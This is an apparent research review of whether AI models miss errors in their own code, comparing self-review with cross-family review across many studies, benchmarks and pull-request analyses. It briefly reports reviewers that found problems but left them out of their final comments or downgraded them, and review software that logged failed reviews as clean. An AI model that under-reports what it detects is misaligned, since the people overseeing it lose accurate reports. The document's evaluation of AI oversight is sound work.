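Differences in question difficulty complicate this result too. Suppose half of the four-option questions are so easy that two models always answer correctly, and on the other half each model picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and each wrong answer with probability 0.2. Their average accuracy is again 0.7. Although they answer each question independently, they agree 64% of the time, so CAPA is 0.25. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend.

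Other evidence suggests that question difficulty explains more of the correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that much of the excess correlation in HELM and Hugging Face data disappeared when a statistical model allowed questions to differ in difficulty. Some correlations became slightly negative. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how this can happen, using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers to one question had nearly independent errors around their average, but different models' averages were wrong in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

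If two models share an error because of their common training, a developer may be able to catch it by using a reviewer from another family. Changing families will help little if the task is hard for nearly every model.

### Do stronger models share more errors or fewer?

The benchmark results suggest that models make more similar errors as they become more accurate. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of common-sense reasoning, seems to support their finding. Weak open-weight models had the most failures in common, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the others.

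The common-sense result is weak evidence, however, because its measure does not adjust for the number of failures, so weak models would look more alike even if their errors were unrelated. The measure divides the number of questions both models fail by the number at least one fails. Two models that each fail 60% of questions independently would score 0.43, and two that each fail 10% would score 0.05.

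Nogueira and colleagues do adjust for the number of failures, so their result needs another explanation, possibly that they mostly compared strong models with weaker ones. The least correlated pair was GPT-OSS, which wrote fully correct programs 80% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 45%. A strong model avoids simple mistakes that several weak models share, such as writing slow programs, so its remaining failures occur on other inputs. The benchmark studies were concerned with pairs of accurate models. Two strong models could share many of their remaining errors even if those errors differ from the ones weaker models make. In line with this, pairs of strong models achieved only a moderate share of the possible gain from voting.

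The two kinds of study also count different things. Kim and colleagues consider only questions that both models got wrong. On these, a weak model may guess among the wrong options, while a strong one may choose the most plausible of them. Two strong models would then agree more often when both are wrong, even if they were rarely wrong on the same question. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key would have a similar effect, since accurate models would all choose the correct option that the key marks as wrong. A model writing code has no short list of wrong answers to choose from, and Nogueira and colleagues recorded only which tests failed, without comparing the wrong outputs.

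The contest results are closer to code review, but they come from twelve models that are now well behind the best. It is still an open question whether today's strongest models share more failures in code than earlier models did.

### From shared failures to missed errors

Shared failures suggest that two models would miss the same errors in review, but they don't prove it. How many errors survive review depends on the covariance between where the generator errs and where the reviewer misses errors, but experiments in which models write programs only measure whether two generators err in the same places.

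The mistakes a model makes when writing code can differ from those it misses when reviewing code. A model that would have calculated the wrong circle itself may notice the mistake in someone else's program, because the code is in front of it and it only has to think of an obtuse triangle. A model that would have written the correct program may also miss the mistake. BOBA-Bench provides evidence of the second case. Each wrong program there came from a model that had completed the same request correctly in another attempt, yet Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs.

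To illustrate how shared errors could distort judging, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. But the calculation assumes that a judge accepts an answer if and only if it would have given the same one, and whether judges do this is the question at issue.

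Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes on a multiple-choice version of the same questions were similar to their own. After the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version.

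This is the strongest evidence that models miss errors because they make the same ones, though none of the questions involved reviewing code. Similar models may also write alike, so a judge's leniency could come partly from the familiar style. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight human-written programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that the people who design tests tend to make the same errors as the people who write the programs.

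A direct test for code would be fairly easy to run, because Ron and colleagues published all their programs. Researchers could give the programs with the wrong circle to models that had made that mistake and to equally capable models that had not. If the first group missed the mistake more often, that would show that models tend to overlook errors they would make themselves, at least for this error.

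## Experiments that change the reviewer and keep the code

Even without knowing why two models miss the same errors, researchers can test whether a different reviewer would catch more of them by giving several reviewers the same code. But reviewers usually differ in both ability and origin, and an experiment with only one generator can't separate their effects. The most informative experiments have each model review its own code and the other models' code.

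### Verifier gain across 37 models

The broadest study, by Lu and colleagues, covered 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its nine benchmarks included logic puzzles, Sudoku, mathematics and factual questions, but no code. Each reviewer saw a question and an answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

Lu and colleagues' main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's success rate. It estimates how much the success rate would improve if the generator kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. They ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well with up to ten attempts, and less well with three.

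Gains were largest when the generator and reviewer came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model reviewed its own code. The pattern was clearest for the strongest models, which came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. However, the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some of the cross-family pairs consist of closely related models.

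Part of the pattern would appear even if reviewers were completely impartial. A strong model would gain less from reviewing its own answers than from reviewing a weaker model's, because its own contain fewer errors to remove. For example, a strong model might accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If it reviews 100 answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, it accepts 54 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 73% correct, a gain of 13 percentage points. If it reviews its own answers, 90% of which are correct, the accepted answers are 94% correct, a gain of 4 points.

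False acceptance rates avoid this problem and show the same pattern. Models that were better at answering the questions accepted a larger share of wrong answers in self-review and same-family review, and a slightly smaller share in cross-family review. But the difference could also arise because strong models' errors are harder to detect.

In a further analysis, Lu and colleagues calculated how predictable each reviewer found each generator's answers, then subtracted the generator's average across all reviewers. This largely amounts to comparing different reviewers of the same generator, so the difficulty of that generator's errors matters much less. Reviewers still accepted more wrong answers when they found the text more predictable. The analysis doesn't adjust for how lenient each reviewer is in general, but it is the study's best evidence that similarity itself matters.

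### Reasoning training and self-checking

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. Average accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. In self-review, the trained models accepted more wrong answers and verifier gain fell. Verifier gain rose in cross-family review, so the gap between the two widened.

One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of answers by Qwen3 and 73% of answers by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of answers by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Keywords are a crude measure of checking, but if the explanation is right, a later review by the same model adds little because the model has already removed the errors it can recognise. It could therefore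 gain nothing from reviewing its own work even if it judged that work impartially.

Reviewers also produced larger gains in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. It isn't clear which kind of task code review resembles. A completed Sudoku grid is far easier to check than to fill in, but finding a subtle error in a program can take as much thought as writing the program.

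### Whether a second model has to be stronger

If similarity is harmful, an equally capable model from another family should be a useful reviewer. Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested this with small open-weight models in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They measured how improbable the first model's answer was under the second model, without asking the second model for a verdict, and checked whether this separated wrong answers from right ones.

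On multiple-choice exam questions, the accuracy gap between the two models made no clear difference to how well the signal worked (a correlation of 0.12). Some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families. On trivia questions with open answers, the signal worked better when the second model was much more accurate than the first (a correlation of 0.63). There was no clear trend on school maths.

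The multiple-choice result may not extend to code. When the answer is a single letter, measuring how improbable it is under the second model is close to checking whether that model would have chosen the same letter. Checking whether the two models' answers agreed did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.75 for the improbability measure. Two correct programs can look very different, so a reviewer can't check a program just by comparing it with the one it would have written. The study also had no pairs in which the second model was weaker than the first.

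### Claude and GPT in every pairing

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests checked the returned program.

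| Draft by | Passed without review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after GPT's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 98 (84.5%) |

Cross-family review produced both the largest improvement and the only decline, which was in Claude's results. Self-review improved GPT's results and made no difference to Claude's. The two improvements and the decline were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the decline was only narrowly so (p = 0.046).

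The counts of fixed and broken programs show how the totals arose.

| Draft by | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT | GPT | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

Neither reviewer fixed many of Claude's ten failing drafts. The problems were probably hard, and Claude may have caught its easier mistakes while writing, since it took more than twice as long per draft as GPT. The reviewers differed mainly in how much of Claude's working code they broke. In one case, GPT replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed.

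### The own-model penalty

With two models in both roles, the own-model penalty is half the difference between the two cross-family results and the two self-review results:

own-model penalty = ½ × [(GPT's drafts after Claude's review + Claude's drafts after GPT's review) − (Claude's drafts after self-review + GPT's drafts after self-review)].

Each model appears once as generator and once as reviewer in both pairs of results. If one model writes better drafts or is a better reviewer in general, that raises both sums equally and cancels out. What remains is the effect of matching a reviewer with its own code. Here it is

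½ × [(89.7 + 82.8) − (91.4 + 84.5)] = −1.7 percentage points.

The negative sign means that reviewers did slightly better with their own model's drafts. By comparison, drafts that Claude reviewed passed 90.5% of the time on average and those that GPT reviewed passed 83.6%, a difference of 6.9 points. Reviewer strength therefore explains these results better than whether the reviewer and the draft came from the same model.

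A rough calculation from the published counts puts the estimate's margin of error at 4 to 6 points in either direction, so a modest penalty remains possible. The figure may also combine two opposite effects. GPT fixed five fewer of GPT's failing drafts than Claude did, and Claude broke ten fewer of Claude's working drafts than GPT did. Reviewers that tend not to change their own code would produce both results, much as the GPT models in BOBA-Bench accepted more of their own wrong code and rejected less of their own correct code. Because most drafts were already correct, making fewer changes helped overall. But Claude may be a more careful reviewer, which would also explain both differences.

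The experiment counts corrected programs, which are only indirect evidence of error detection. A reviewer could notice a bug and fail to fix it, or ignore the draft and solve the problem again. The results are consistent with some reviews being new solutions, since 104 of GPT's drafts passed after Claude's review, almost as many as the 106 problems Claude solved by itself. GPT's improvement from 83 to 98 in self-review might also come from having a second attempt. Testing this would have required a condition in which each model tried the problem again without seeing a draft. At least one "fix" involved no programming error, since the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the program.

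The prompt may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, since it didn't require the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needed any. The reviewer broke 13 working programs, which it couldn't have done if it had only commented on the code.

For these two models, choosing the better generator mattered more than how the review was arranged. Claude alone passed 91.4% of problems at 23 cents each, while GPT drafts reviewed by Claude passed 89.7% at 44 cents each. The same own-model penalty could be calculated for other pairs of models, and Greptile, which sells automated code review, has run Claude Code and Codex on their own and each other's pull requests.

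### When the ranking depends on the rule

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured detection directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the short Python functions that were reviewed. Dong selected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Each reviewer read every function eight times and labelled each problem it found as blocking or advisory. The main rule rejected a function if any of the eight readings produced a blocking finding. Dong also tried a stricter rule that rejected a function for any finding, blocking or advisory.

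| Reviewer | Grounds for rejection | Wrong code rejected | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Blocking finding | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| A stronger Claude model | Blocking finding | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| A stronger Claude model | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Under the main rule, the cross-family reviewer (GPT) was clearly more useful than the same-family reviewer (Claude), which rejected wrong and correct code at almost the same low rate. When any finding counted as a rejection, Claude was more useful. It rejected wrong code 25 percentage points more often than correct code, compared with 15 points for GPT. Claude had evidently reported problems in many of the wrong functions but labelled them advisory.

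The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the choice of reviewer. When Dong added a sentence telling GPT to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, GPT rejected 31 points more of the wrong code and 21 points more of the correct code. So an experiment that compares reviewers under a single prompt and rule can produce a large difference that another reasonable setup would remove or reverse.

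The reviewers also ran with different settings, the Claude model at temperature 0, which makes repeated outputs nearly identical, and GPT at its default. Eight varied readings have more chances to produce a blocking finding than eight similar ones. With a single reading, the gap between the reviewers under the main rule was 10 points instead of 26.

Dong's second experiment included true self-review. Haiku and GPT-5.6 Terra each reviewed Haiku's solutions to steps of scientific programming problems, again with eight readings. In the version of the task that described each step most clearly, GPT rejected 73% of the wrong programs and 36% of the correct ones, while Haiku rejected about 26% and 18%. Haiku was therefore much worse at telling wrong programs from correct ones, but it is a small model and may be a poor reviewer of anyone's code. The models did not also review programs by GPT, so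 an own-model penalty cannot be calculated.

Another of Dong's comparisons holds kinship constant, because GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra come from the same developer and neither is related to Haiku. With four readings each on the short functions, Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the wrong code than Terra and rejected about the same share of the correct code. Reviewer strength alone can therefore make a sizeable difference to how much wrong code is caught.

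### Outside reviewers and planted errors

For the October study, Song reused the 30 Korean files from the test of fresh sessions, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written and which contained 150 planted errors. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed every file. The table gives F1 scores for reviews in new sessions, with and without the user's original request.

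| Reviewer | File only | File and request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but neither of its scores differed significantly from Claude's 28.6%. Gemini Flash, the lightweight reviewer, did no better than the 27.1% Claude scored when reviewing its own work in the original session, which suggests that a different origin is not enough to make a good reviewer. Flash's file-only score leaves out eight failed sessions, and counting those as reviews that found nothing lowers it to 24.6%.

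Only a third of the files were code, and Claude did better than GPT-5.4 at reviewing its own work on those files. With the same file-only prompt, Claude scored 40.7% on code and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%, while on the tutorials GPT-5.4 led by 40.7% to 24.5%. The study's slight overall advantage for an outside reviewer therefore doesn't apply to code. However, ten files are too few to establish that self-review is better for code, and Song did not test the difference. Claude had also planted the errors, so they may have been of a kind that it tends to check for.

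Some false alarms were characteristic of outside reviewers, which sometimes reported that a feature or tool in the file did not exist, presumably because it was missing from their own training data. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 9.4% of outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps or habits of this sort. A model reviewing its own output is less likely to find the tools unfamiliar, because it chose them.

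### Finding different errors

Two reviewers with similar scores may still find different errors. In the first run, with the file-only prompt, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found the same 35 errors, so together they found 85. Their overlap is 35/85, or 41%, by the Jaccard index, which Song also used to compare sessions.

This overlap is fairly low, but higher than chance. If the two reviewers had found errors independently, they would have shared about 24 and found 96 between them. Some of the planted errors were presumably easy for both models and others hard for both, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's argument. Averaged over all runs, the overlap was 46% between Claude and GPT and 52% between two Claude reviews. Changing the model therefore had a modest effect on which errors the reviewer found.

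One Claude review and one GPT review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews, a significant difference after correction (p = 0.006). But the GPT review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so much of the gain could come from adding a better review rather than from combining families.

It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT reviews. On the 29 files where every session succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and two GPT reviews found 76. The difference of 4 percentage points was not significant (95% interval −2 to 10). Song's data therefore support adding a strong outside review, but they can't show that the two reviewers need to come from different families.

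Even that advantage may depend on the errors having been planted. Song repeated the comparison using published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of genuine mistakes by GPT-4 and Llama 2, though again not in code. A mixed pair of reviewers found 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model that had written them, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In each subset where mixing found more errors, it also produced more false alarms. The models date from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current reviewers.

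### Replacing the reviewer or adding a second one

Replacing self-review with an outside review takes about the same number of model calls, so it makes sense if the new reviewer is better at judging the generator's code. An unrelated model isn't necessarily better. Reviews by GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse, and Gemini Flash was no better a reviewer than Claude. Replacement also loses the errors that only the original reviewer would have found. There were 21 of these in Song's first run. There may also be no adequate replacement, since Cuadron and Gupta found that none of the ten reviewers in BOBA-Bench could reliably tell wrong code from correct code.

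Adding a second reviewer keeps the first one's findings but also adds false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each miss 50% of wrong programs and reject 15% of correct ones, and a program needs approval from both. If their verdicts are independent, only 25% of wrong programs get through, but about 28% of correct ones are rejected. If the reviewers always agree, 50% of wrong programs still get through and 15% of correct ones are rejected. Less correlated reviewers therefore catch more errors together but also reject more correct programs.

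In Dong's results, a pool of 20 readings from three groups of reviewers caught 48% of the wrong functions, while eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 30%. But the pool also rejected 36% of the correct functions, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The gap between the two rates was 12 points for the pool and 14 for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the pool was stricter but no better at telling wrong code from correct code.

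Additional reviewers will look better in studies that report only the errors found. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) analysed 18 reviews from one software team, in which two to four models independently examined the same work. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56%) were found by only one model. Stone calculates that, on average, models from one provider found 33.6% of the defects and models from two providers found 57.1%.

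The second provider's contribution is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The calculation counts a defect as missed even if the provider never reviewed the code that contained it. In code they had reviewed, seven of the eight model versions found between 47% and 64% of the confirmed defects. Also, no model reviewed the same code twice, so it is unknown how much a second review by the first provider would have added.

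That missing comparison matters because repeated reviews vary a lot. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several versions of a two-family review pipeline three times on each of eight cases with a planted defect. Two versions with identical first-round prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 of the 24 first-round attempts. In one comparison, adding a second round seemed to help, raising the number of successes from 14 to 22, and a test that treated all 24 attempts as independent gave a p-value of 0.017. But attempts on the same case tend to succeed or fail together, and treating the eight cases as the units raised the p-value to 0.06.

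Kwon also ran the second round with and without the other family's findings. It found the defect 18 times with them and 22 times without them, which is not a clear difference. In this small sample, the second round never lost a defect that the first had found, so adding it did not reduce detection.

A developer who can afford two reviews could use a mixed pair or get both from the best available reviewer. Only Song, among these researchers, compared these options with the number of reviews held equal, and the result was inconclusive. A third reviewer added even less in Song's data, raising the share of planted errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

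## Evidence from real pull requests

Most of the experiments so far used contest problems, short functions or planted errors. Real pull requests contain the errors that models make in working software, where requirements are often vague and the surrounding code matters. But studying them raises two problems. Nobody assigns code-writing models to tasks at random, so one model's pull requests may come from different projects than another's and contain harder bugs. Researchers also have no complete list of the errors, so measured recall leaves out any bug that everyone missed.

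AI coding products often review their own pull requests. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents in public GitHub records and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them. The product that wrote the pull request reviewed 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed 45,269, including some that received both kinds of review. Three of the four products with enough data left 58–65% more comments on average on their own pull requests than on those of other products.

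Most of this difference came from a small number of pull requests with very many comments, so it may not mean that products are stricter with their own code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not match the pull requests for size or language. Their records don't include which model each product was running or which comments were correct, so they can't be used to determine whether self-review misses more errors.

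### One reviewer and several authors

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for the company's own code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the Codex generator. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in model-written code.

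Both differences could mean that the model overlooks its own errors, but Codex's bugs may be harder to find. A reviewer from another model family could have helped separate these explanations, but the test did not include one.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of benchmark tasks, has the same difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, reading only the code and the change, found 16–17% of the known problems in its own programs, 27–28% of those in GPT-5.5's and 24–27% of those in Gemini 3.8 Flash's. It was no worse at reviewing GPT-5.5's code than Gemini's, which is some evidence against leniency toward the whole family. However, its own programs had only 185 known problems, compared with 355 for GPT-5.5 and 342 for Gemini, and those 185 may have been subtler.

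### Greptile's comparison of Claude and GPT

Greptile's comparison avoids this problem by having two models review both sets of code. For *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, with about 1,500 known bugs in total. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times. The table shows their average recall of high-severity bugs.

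| Pull requests by | Found by Opus 4.7 | Found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

For each set of code, the model from the other family found slightly more. Calculated as before, the own-model penalty is

½ × [(62.0 + 53.7) − (60.0 + 50.5)] = 2.6 percentage points.

GPT-5.5 and Opus both found a larger share of the bugs in Claude's code than in Codex's. Opus found 60.0% of the bugs in Claude's code and 53.7% of those in Codex's. The bugs in Codex's pull requests were harder to find, with detection rates an average of 8.9 percentage points lower across the two reviewers. Caridad's claim that both models find more bugs in the other model's code than in their own therefore holds only when comparing reviewers of the same code, where the model that didn't write the code found more of the bugs.

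The penalty is also small enough to be due to chance. Caridad gives no margin of error, but a rough calculation puts it at 2 to 3 points or more in either direction. The same two models had a penalty of −1.7 points in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, which measured corrected programs instead of reported bugs, and that result is not clearly different from zero either.

The labels "Claude" and "Codex" are also approximate. Caridad identified each pull request's author from commit notes, title tags and branch names such as "codex/". These don't always show which version of a model wrote the code, so some reviews counted as self-review may be same-family review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't accept a branch name as sufficient evidence of authorship, because users can choose any name. Mislabelled pull requests would make the measured penalty smaller than the true penalty.

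### Where the known bugs came from

Caridad compiled the list of known bugs using sentiment analysis, votes for and against comments, and the later history of the code. The use of votes suggests that earlier reviewers had raised many of these bugs, and Greptile's reviewer usually runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Bugs that both families tend to overlook are therefore probably underrepresented. The list may also favour whichever family did more of the earlier reviewing, which would distort the measured own-model penalty unless the earlier reviewers were similar for both sets of code.

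A language model checked whether each comment matched a known bug, and Caridad reports no human review of the results. Caridad also gives no figures for false alarms, but says that Opus produced far more comments than it should have. Greptile has a commercial interest in the finding because it has used it to build a feature that sends each pull request to a model from the other family.

The change to GPT's prompt matters more for anyone choosing a reviewer. At first, GPT-5.5 posted 1 or 2 comments per review while Opus posted 7 or 8, and GPT's recall was very low. Caridad then told GPT to aim for 7 to 10 comments, and its recall rose. The published comparison appears to use the changed prompt. GPT led Opus by only 2 points on Claude's code, so Claude would probably have been the better reviewer of its own code if GPT had used Codex's standard review.

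The reasoning records help explain the low recall. In one review, GPT identified a deadlock, in which two processes wait for each other indefinitely, but left it out of its final comments. Similarly, in Dong's experiment, the Claude reviewer labelled many problems as merely advisory. A low score can therefore reflect what a model reports as well as what it detects.

### Whether models miss the kinds of bug they write

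Caridad also claims that models are more likely to miss the kinds of bug they introduce most often. This could explain why a model might catch fewer bugs in its own code, and the claim can be tested against the published figures.

| Kind of bug | Share of Claude's bugs | Share of Codex's bugs | Found by Opus 4.7 | Found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | 35.1% | 24.2% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
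| Semantic intent | 21.4% | 27.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Error handling | 18.4% | 22.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% |
| Security | 9.4% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| Performance | 5.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.1% |
| Contract and schema | 4.7% | 5.2% | 46.6% | 50.2% |
| User interface | 4.3% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 59.3% |
| Build breakage | 1.7% | 2.8% | 58.8% | 82.4% |

The claim that models are worst at finding the kinds of bugs they write most often is, taken literally, wrong for Claude. The most common kind of bug in Claude's code is missing behaviour, which Opus finds more often than any other kind except security bugs. The claim fits GPT better, because the most common kind in Codex's code is semantic intent, which GPT finds least often. But Opus also finds semantic intent bugs least often, so they may just be hard to find.

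Comparing the two models supports the claim better. In six of the eight bug categories, the model that writes relatively more of that kind of bug is worse at finding it. The two exceptions are contract/schema bugs and build breakage. If each category were a coin toss, six or more would match about 14% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

The difference in the mix of bugs between the two sets of code also accounts for little of the penalty. If each reviewer found every kind of bug at the rate in the table, regardless of who wrote the code, that difference would produce a penalty of only about 0.6 points. The other 2 points must come from differences within the categories or from chance.

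### A pilot without self-review

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, also had Claude and Codex review each other's work, but on a much smaller scale. An agent wrote 20 tasks that asked for analysis of a real codebase but no changes to it, so the reviewers checked answers rather than pull requests. They raised at least one important point about eight of the 20 answers (40%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 64%).

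Codex did so for six of Claude's ten answers, and Claude for two of Codex's ten. A gap that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, and the two sets of tasks were different. One Claude model made all the judgments about importance. The pilot shows that a cross-family reviewer can find something useful. It doesn't show that such a reviewer finds more than self-review would, because neither model reviewed its own answers.

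Xu and Chen also found that their software could record a failed review as a clean one. In tests with simulated reviewers, it logged a review as complete even when only 1% of the text had reached the reviewer, as long as the reply looked like a normal approval. Reviews that found nothing in records of real pull requests may also have failed in some way.

### Defects that only one model found

In Stone's case study, 56.5% of the confirmed defects had only one finder. Chance could produce a similar figure even if the models did not have different blind spots. If two reviewers each independently have a 50% chance of noticing any defect, both find 25% of the defects, exactly one finds 50%, and both miss 25%. The missed defects are not listed, so 67% of the known defects have only one finder. With three reviewers the share would be 43%, and with four 27%.

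Each piece of work in the study had two to four reviewers, so 56.5% is not surprising. The same calculation would apply to repeated readings by one model if what it notices varies by chance between readings.

The gain from adding a second provider may come partly from having another review. Stone could not test this, because no model reviewed the same code twice. Every reviewer revised its report once, but the revision overwrote the original.

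Some of the reviewers were Claude Opus models reading code that Opus had written in a separate session. They missed some defects that models from other families caught, but they were the only reviewers to find six others, including two that Stone ranks among the most consequential. A Claude model helped draft the lists of confirmed defects, which could have favoured the Claude reviewers.

Other evidence suggests that a model reviewing the same code again can find many issues that it missed the first time. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 real pull requests, using the changes that human reviewers had requested as the list of known issues. Only 27 correctly identified issues appeared in all five runs of one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9% of the known issues in a single review and 30.4% in ten reviews combined.

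### Three reviews by one model or by three

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that Stone's study lacks. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, human reviewers had caught the bug before the change merged, and in the other half, the bug had escaped review and was fixed later. A reviewer succeeds if one of its five highest-ranked comments identifies the known bug.

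The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol alone, three of its reviews combined, and a combination of one review each by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last row is for a single GPT-5.6 Sol review with a prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings.

| Arrangement | Bugs caught by humans | Bugs that escaped | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews, same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
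| Three reviews, different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| One review, comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

Reviews by three different models did no better than three reviews by one model. Both improved on a single review by only a few points, and switching to the comprehensive prompt helped at least as much at about a quarter of the cost. That prompt also produced more comments, and the benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so part of its advantage may come from commenting more, which could leave developers with more false alarms to check.

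This is good evidence that mixing model families is not automatically worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about self-review, because Yang and colleagues did not separate the results by who wrote the code. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote most of them. Mixing families might help more when one of the reviewing models also wrote the code.

Reviewers from different families can also miss the same bug because the pull request is misleading. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition in the code was wrong, but a comment and the pull request's description both described the intended behaviour. All the models approved the condition, so switching between them would not have caught the bug.

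On CRBugBench, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs overall, listing about six findings per pull request with no penalty for wrong ones. The same model accepted 89% of wrong programs in BOBA-Bench, but that task was very different because the model had to accept or reject each program as a whole.

Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure depends on how they built the benchmark. Humans had caught exactly half of the bugs because the researchers selected 500 of each kind, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the others:

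50% + (0.5 × 64.2%) = 82.1%.

If human reviewers had caught 80% of the bugs instead, the same results would give a combined figure of 92.8%. The separate rates don't depend on the share that humans caught. Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, and it missed about a fifth of those they had caught.

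## What running the code adds, and where the expected answer comes from

A model reading code can confuse what a program is meant to do with what it does. The models Gu and colleagues tested often predicted the output of a correct program when given an incorrect one. Running the code avoids this mistake, because the computer executes the code as written. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper on having models use the results of running programs to repair them. Coding agents now do this routinely.

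But running a program shows only what it does. Suppose a function splits 20 items into pages of ten and returns three pages, the last one empty. Running the function reveals the empty page, but a test will flag it only if the test's author expected two pages.

Some failures need no expected answer. A program that crashes or never finishes is wrong under almost any requirement. For other errors, the chance that a test detects the error is

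P(detects the error) = P(triggers the error) × P(expects the right answer, given that it triggers the error).

A test triggers an error if the faulty program and a correct one behave differently on it. If half of a model's tests trigger the error, and 60% of those have the right expected answer, then 30% of the tests detect it. A model that misread the requirement may repeat the misreading in its tests. In that case, none of the tests that trigger the error have the right expected answer, however many inputs the model tries.

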